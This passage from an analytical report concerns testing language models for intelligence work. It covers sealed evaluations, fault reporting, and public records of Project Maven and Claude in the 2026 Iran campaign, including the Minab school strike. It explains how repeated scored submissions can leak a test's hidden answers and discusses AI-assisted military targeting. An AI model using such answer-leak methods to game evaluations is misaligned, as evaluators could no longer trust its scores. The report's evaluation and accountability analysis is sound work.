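3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the operator sends in the encrypted reports and correct answers.
4. The program runs the test, releases the agreed scores and deletes everything else.

This works best when a computer can do the scoring, as with multiple-choice questions. Summaries usually need human graders who read both the summary and the report, so the operator's cleared staff would have to grade them inside the enclave. The developer would learn the model's score but not what it got wrong.

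Scores can also reveal the answers. If a test has 300 yes-or-no questions and a developer can submit as many models as it likes, the developer could change one answer at a time, see whether the score rises or falls, and learn every correct answer after about 300 submissions. The owner of the data should therefore limit the number of attempts or release only rounded scores.

In July 2026, NIST launched a simpler version, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which relies on a trusted host instead of encryption. Data providers submit a dataset and a task, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data. AITE began with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST (2026) plans to expand it to hundreds of tests.

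| AITE test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost |

The figures come from NIST's *AITE Overview*. All three tests combine images with text, and none resembles intelligence analysis. The detection cost function in the last row is the most relevant measure for targeting because, unlike F1, it can weight misses and false alarms differently.

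AITE also isn't meant for classified material. NIST protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material below Confidential, and publishes the results with the models' names. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that models won't necessarily score similarly on new data. Still, a research centre with secure facilities could use the same design for classified reports. An agency would supply the reports, several developers would supply models, and the agency would get a comparison on its own work without building the test system.

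### Error categories and incident reports

Staff can also describe a model's failures in daily use with fault labels like those for graded reports, such as "cited report does not exist". An official checks the total for each label before it goes to the developer. For a serious failure, staff can write an incident report that gives the model version, the type of task, the fault and its consequences, but leaves out places, dates and names.

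A careless release can reveal a number that officials meant to withhold. If an agency reports 60 faults in total and gives counts of 20, 17 and 19 for three of the four categories, anyone can work out that the fourth has 4. Broad ranges such as "10 to 50" are safer, as are reports that cover several months or several units.

Vague reports are a more common problem. A developer told only that a model "misread a document" can't tell whether the cause was the language, the length or a bad scan. Staff also report only the faults they notice, so their complaints will undercount warnings the model omitted. An operator should therefore count faults in a random sample that graders have checked, and use complaints only to find new types of fault.

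A label is far more useful when it comes with an invented example that the developer can work on. A cleared analyst can write a short fictional report that should cause the same mistake, run it through the model to confirm that it does, and send it out with the label. This takes perhaps an hour per fault.

### One model update from start to finish

Suppose the command that receives 400 reports a night is about to replace its summarising model. It already has 300 old reports with reference answers, and it wants to finish within 30 days.

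| Days | Work | What crosses the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Developer's public tests and installation | Model, test kit and public results go in |
| 6–14 | Operator's sealed test | Nothing |
| 15–22 | Trial use | Nothing |
| 23–30 | Decision and error report | Two pages and some invented examples go out |

The developer reports that the new model makes serious errors in 1.5% of summaries of news reports and 8% of summaries of transcripts. The old model's rates were 2% and 12%. The command's work is 30% news reports and 70% transcripts, so its staff can predict an overall rate of about 6%, down from 9%. They install the model and run the developer's kit. The model scores 93% on the classified network and 94% at the developer's office, so the installation looks sound.

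The team then has the new model summarise the 300 sealed reports. The team has decided in advance to accept the new model unless it is clearly worse than the old one, either overall or on a dangerous type of fault. The graders don't know which model wrote which summary, and the team adds 30 of the old model's summaries to check that the grading hasn't become stricter or more lenient. Grading the 330 summaries takes five analysts a little over a week.

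| | New model correct | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model correct** | 265 | 8 |
| **Old model wrong** | 17 | 10 |

The old model was wrong on 27 reports (9%) and the new one on 18 (6%), as expected from the public results. Only the 25 reports on which the models differed help to show which is better. The new model was right on 17 of these and the old one on 8. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time, so the new model is probably better, but the team can't be sure.

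The eight new errors matter more than the average. In six of them, the original report breaks off mid-sentence and the new model invents an ending. The team finds 40 more incomplete reports and tests both models on them. The new model invents endings for nine reports, and the old model for one. This fault is dangerous enough to block the update, so the team changes the software to detect incomplete reports and pass them to analysts without a summary.

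With that change, the trial runs for a week, and the software sends half of each night's reports to each model at random. Graders compare 100 of the new model's summaries with the originals and find no new type of error. But records show that analysts opened the original report 30% of the time with the old model and only 18% with the new one, probably because the new summaries read better. The sealed test couldn't have found this because it didn't involve analysts. The team puts the key passage from the original beside each summary and adopts the new model, keeping the old one ready in case errors rise.

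Finally, an analyst writes 40 incomplete reports about a fictional port, and the new model makes up an ending for 11 of them. The command sends these reports to the developer with the model version, the settings and the label "invented the ending of an incomplete document". It doesn't send the sealed reports or the number of real documents affected.

The developer runs the 40 examples on its own copy. If that copy also invents about ten endings, the fault is in the model, and the developer can work on it for the next version. If it invents none, the cause is more likely to be the integrator's instructions or software, and the command should take the problem to the integrator. Either way, the developer has seen the examples and may train on them, so the analyst has to write new ones before the next update.

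## Records from actual operations

Records of real use could show whether a system performs as well as its tests predicted. American forces have used Maven in combat since 2017 and have had a language model in it since late 2024, so such records exist. The figures officials have released are mostly about speed and volume. The few public figures on accuracy are for image recognition rather than language models.

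### Early figures for image recognition

Maven's first product reached the Middle East in December 2017. It labelled objects in video from small reconnaissance drones, and a week into combat trials it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps later helped turn the software into a targeting tool. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in 2020 in which the program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. Once they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

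According to press reports in 2024, human analysts working with the corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Maven software. Maven's training images came mostly from deserts, and it did worse in other terrain. These figures are now out of date, and newer vision software may be much better.

They were also hard to interpret at the time, because the 60% could have been recall, meaning Maven missed 40% of the vehicles present, or precision, meaning 40% of its labels were wrong.

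Speed rose far more clearly. Van Roo reports in *Measuring the Machines that Kill* that by 2024 a senior targeting officer could process 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it, which cut the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. His sources include a case study of the corps, Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). If 2% of the officer's approvals were wrong at either speed, wrong approvals would rise from 0.6 to 1.6 an hour. The total over a campaign would rise only if the unit used the time it saved to approve more targets. A unit that used the time to recheck each target might make fewer mistakes than before.

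### The Iran campaign

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. That is an average of about 340 targets a day.

Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A generated target is only a proposal, but people writing about the war sometimes confuse proposals with strikes. Shoker and Dorsey mention roughly 1,000 targets a day. At that rate, the total over 38 days would be nearly three times the number of targets struck. Kane and Chaudhry also give a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day, citing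 a book on Maven. This is so far above the daily average of strikes that it presumably describes how many targets the system can process.

Officials have also reported that staff used 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day during the campaign, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. This shows that staff used language models heavily, but not what they used them for or how often the answers were right.

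Accounts of the language model's role differ considerably. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story, reports that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, and that adding Claude sped up the campaign. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a much smaller role for the model. Van Roo, who worked on Maven from 2018 to 2020 and now runs a company that sells AI software to the Defense Department, also thinks the model's role was limited.

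| Account | What the language model did | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kane and Chaudhry | Generated and ranked about 1,000 targets on the first day | Washington Post report |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | With Maven, turned weeks of planning into real-time operations | Two anonymous people familiar with its use |
| Klare | Helped commanders list targets by type and rank them | No source named for this point |
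| Albergotti | Scanned and summarised documents | Former officials and people familiar with the campaign |
| Van Roo | Answered questions and processed text; almost certainly did not rank targets | Public sources and his own experience |

Some of the disagreement may be about wording. If an officer asks for all missile batteries in a province, and the model turns the request into a database search and summarises the results, a reporter could fairly write that it generated a target list, while an engineer could fairly call it a search tool. Also, not every statement about Maven applies to Claude. Palantir's documentation lists computer vision and generative AI as separate capabilities, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

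### The strike on the school in Minab

In the first hours of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as parents were coming to take their children home. A UN fact-finding mission found that two missiles hit the school and 157 people died, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. However, Iranian state media reported 182 dead, and Just Security describes three missile strikes.

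Two officials told Turse (2026, *Pentagon Report*) that a preliminary American inquiry found within two weeks that the United States had hit the school through a "targeting error". The government has not officially accepted responsibility.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 a wall separated it from the base, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, but American records still described the site as military. One official told Turse that Central Command had used long outdated coordinates from another defence agency.

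The official target database belongs to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that each entry has a number and an office responsible for keeping it current, and that in this case the office was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. The software dates from the 1980s and depends on people typing in changes. Its replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.

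That investigation found that an analyst had flagged the changes at the site in 2019. The analyst used a tool with no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry.

Commanders did receive a more general warning. According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN that senior officers had seen messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and needed rechecking. Two of the sources said the officers went ahead for the sake of "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. The military has an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone ordered it for this site.

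Staff cuts may have contributed. The Defense Department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, according to a Department report cited by Shoker and Dorsey. Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the school before the strike, and linked their absence partly to the cuts, EconoTimes reports. A former Pentagon official quoted by KTNV called the strike a natural result of the cuts and of Defense Secretary Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. That claim goes further than the evidence, because planners added hundreds of sites to the list in the last weeks before the war, and even 40 specialists might not have reached this one. But a specialist who did look at it would have had a good chance of recognising a school, since an Associated Press analysis found civilian features visible from the air.

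### Competing accounts of AI's part

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for war with Iran for decades. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school.

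Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven in September. People involved in the internal review said that records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted the system's recommendations too much, which is what automation bias would look like outside the laboratory. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

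These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People left the wrong label in the database. Maven may then have passed it on with a recommendation, and the people reviewing the recommendation did not catch the error. If so, the software did not create the error, but it failed to stop it and its speed left people less time to do so.

None of these accounts shows that a language model made a mistake, but Van Roo describes one way it could have. A database screen with a field reading "last verified 2013" makes it obvious that the information is old, while a model asked about the same site might write a confident paragraph that leaves out the date. He doesn't know whether this happened at Minab. Claude's output for the site, if there was any, would show whether it did, but nobody has published it.

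Albergotti's claim that AI would have avoided the error is also unproven. A system that searched the web and compared recent images with old ones might well have found the school, but a model given only the image might not have. In Vals AI's test on satellite pictures of Minab, one leading model marked the school as a target in most trials.

### The inquiry and the repairs

In March, the military opened a formal investigation that included interviews with everyone from the planners to those who fired the missiles, according to Michigan Public (2026). An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command has held it since.

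After a strike, staff normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually at the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage for Minab, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. His sources said that Central Command had also restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have learned from them. A US official disputed part of this, saying that the investigation replaced the third stage and that the delay came from failures going back years.

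In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections in November. As of 23 October, the Defense Department had not published the report or announced a release date.

Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for publication. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the command worked with Palantir and the Department's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter rules for updating old targets.

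These are sensible fixes, but Maven still can't correct the official database, so a wrong label stays until a person changes it. More warnings help only if somebody has time to act on them, and commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings before the strike. If Maven flagged 200 of 1,000 proposed targets and each took half an hour to recheck, the work would take 100 hours. Ten analysts could manage that in a day or two, but the temptation to skip it would be strong on the first day of a war. No public figures show how many outdated entries the new checks catch or how often they raise false alarms.

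### Users' accounts and claimed savings

Officials who work with these systems give mixed reports. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had proved its worth and taken a large burden off analysts, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". He thinks models help with research and searching data but can't replace an analyst's judgement. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, praised AI mainly for personnel and logistics work, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*.

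Damchik usefully separates two jobs that vendors often sell together, but his view is one official's opinion, without figures, and he may not have seen how every agency uses the newest models. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article about the Army's V Corps from DVIDS, the military's own news service, is more enthusiastic. It credits Maven with helping staff run scenarios and decide faster, but an officer in the article says that success depends on properly structured data and simpler tools.

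Detailed accounts from users of GenAI.mil, the Department's portal for unclassified work, are hard to find, and the public evidence is mostly about adoption. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the Department's employees were using AI in June and that nobody had established whether the work was any good. A 1,775% increase means almost 19 times as much use as before, but staff who asked again after getting poor answers would also have raised the total.

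The most striking claim about time comes from a Defense Department report to Congress, which describes a 97% reduction in the time needed to validate information about civilians during an Army exercise. At that rate, a five-hour check would take nine minutes. The report credits the Civilian Protection Center with developing a map layer of the civilian environment for Maven, along with an AI assistant called AskSage.

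Shoker and Dorsey object that faster checking isn't necessarily better, that nobody has independently verified the figure, and that results from one exercise may not hold in another environment. They also ask why the military wasn't already using the tools if the tools protect civilians. The claim would be much more informative if the Department had also planted errors in the exercise data and reported how many its staff found with and without the tools.

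If the quality did hold up, analysts could check 33 sites in the time one used to take, and a rushed staff might check a school it would otherwise have skipped. But the same report records the cut from about 40 staff to nine, so the Department may have used the tools to manage with fewer people instead of checking more sites.

| Public figure | What it measures | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| 80% in the first trials; later 60%, against 84% for people | Accuracy | Computer vision |
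| 80 targets an hour, up from 30 | Speed | Maven before it had Claude |
| About 1,000 targets generated in a day | Volume | Maven with Claude |
| 20 billion tokens a day | Usage | Language models |
| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Volume | The whole campaign |
| 97% less time to validate civilian data | Speed | Map layer and AI assistant |

### Why these records don't give an error rate

An error rate needs a *denominator*, the number of cases in which the error could have happened. The total of 13,000 strikes is the wrong denominator for judging a language model, because nobody outside knows how many of the strikes involved one. Suppose investigators eventually find that 13 strikes hit the wrong building, an overall rate of 0.1%. If a language model had summarised the file for 2,000 of the strikes, including eight of those 13, the rate would be 0.4% with the model and about 0.05% without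 it.

Even that comparison could mislead, because staff might use the model mainly for complicated sites in cities, where people working without it would also make more mistakes. A fair comparison needs similar targets handled with and without the model, and no such figures are public. The older process also had flaws. The Decoder reports that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

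Death tolls can't replace an error rate either. Shoker and Dorsey cite the monitoring group Airwars, which documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days. By the UN mission's count, Minab alone accounts for about 9% of them. The total doesn't measure how many strikes hit the wrong target, because one mistaken strike can kill many people, and a strike on a real military target can kill civilians nearby.

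In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined how civilian harm in Somalia changed after American forces introduced Maven's vision software there in December 2017. He found that harm increased and found no evidence that AI reduced it. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so he could not compare strikes with and without it. More strikes or looser rules could also have raised the toll.

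Ground truth after a strike is hard to establish even when investigators want it. In Minab, anonymous sources disagreed about what the military had thought the building was. One told the Washington Post that it was listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. If planners aimed at the school believing it was a factory, a report on the missile's accuracy would record a hit on the intended target.

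Shabibi describes a 2019 case from Syria with the same difficulty. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The detection would count as correct in a test of object recognition, since there was a vehicle, but the vision software had not determined whether it was a legitimate target.

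Logs could settle some of these disputes. They might show whether Claude summarised the file on the school, whether any summary it wrote included the date of the intelligence, and whether an officer opened the original file. Public accounts rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may be protecting themselves or their agency. Bloomberg, CNN and the Los Angeles Times agree that the information was outdated, so that part is fairly solid. But their sources may overlap, and the evidence for excessive trust in Maven comes mainly from Bloomberg's sources.

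### What a useful incident record would contain

An incident record should let someone who was not there work out where the error began, who or what passed it on, and why nobody stopped it. The table lists the information such a record needs and what the public knows about Minab.

| Item | What to record | Public knowledge of Minab |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, version, instructions and settings | Maven was in use; any part played by the language model is unknown |
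| Data | Each source and the date someone last checked it | Years out of date; the file itself is unpublished |
| Output | The recommendation and any warnings with it | A reported recommendation, but not its wording |
| Review | Who checked it, for how long, and which originals they opened | Unknown |
| Objections | Earlier notes and alerts, and what people did about them | A note from 2019 and bypassed warnings, from anonymous sources |
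| Outcome | What was at the site, and how investigators know | A school; counts of the dead differ |
| Similar cases | How many such recommendations there were, and how many proved wrong | Unknown |

People usually leave out the last item because an investigator looking at one disaster has no reason to count the recommendations that turned out well. Someone has to count them routinely from the first day of use.

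The record should also include errors that people caught in time. If reviewers catch 19 of every 20 wrong recommendations, a record of only bad strikes leaves out 95% of the errors. Near misses are also easier to discuss honestly, because nobody has died. Testers can learn as much from a near miss, such as the mistranslated word for "payment" in Gaza, as from a strike.

Most of the information in these records would have to stay classified, but some could be released. About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong at Minab and what the Department was doing to prevent a repeat. Such an account could state that the source was seven years old and that the software displayed no warning, without naming the satellite or the analyst.

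Testers could also build tests from the details. Van Roo lists detecting outdated information first among the things to measure. An analyst could invent a naval base where a wall now separates one building from the rest, write a main file on the building that nobody has checked for seven years, and add a later note that mentions children. Testers would ask the model for a summary of the building 100 times, in different words, and count how often the summary included the date and the note. They would run the test again without the note to see whether the model still warned that the file was old.
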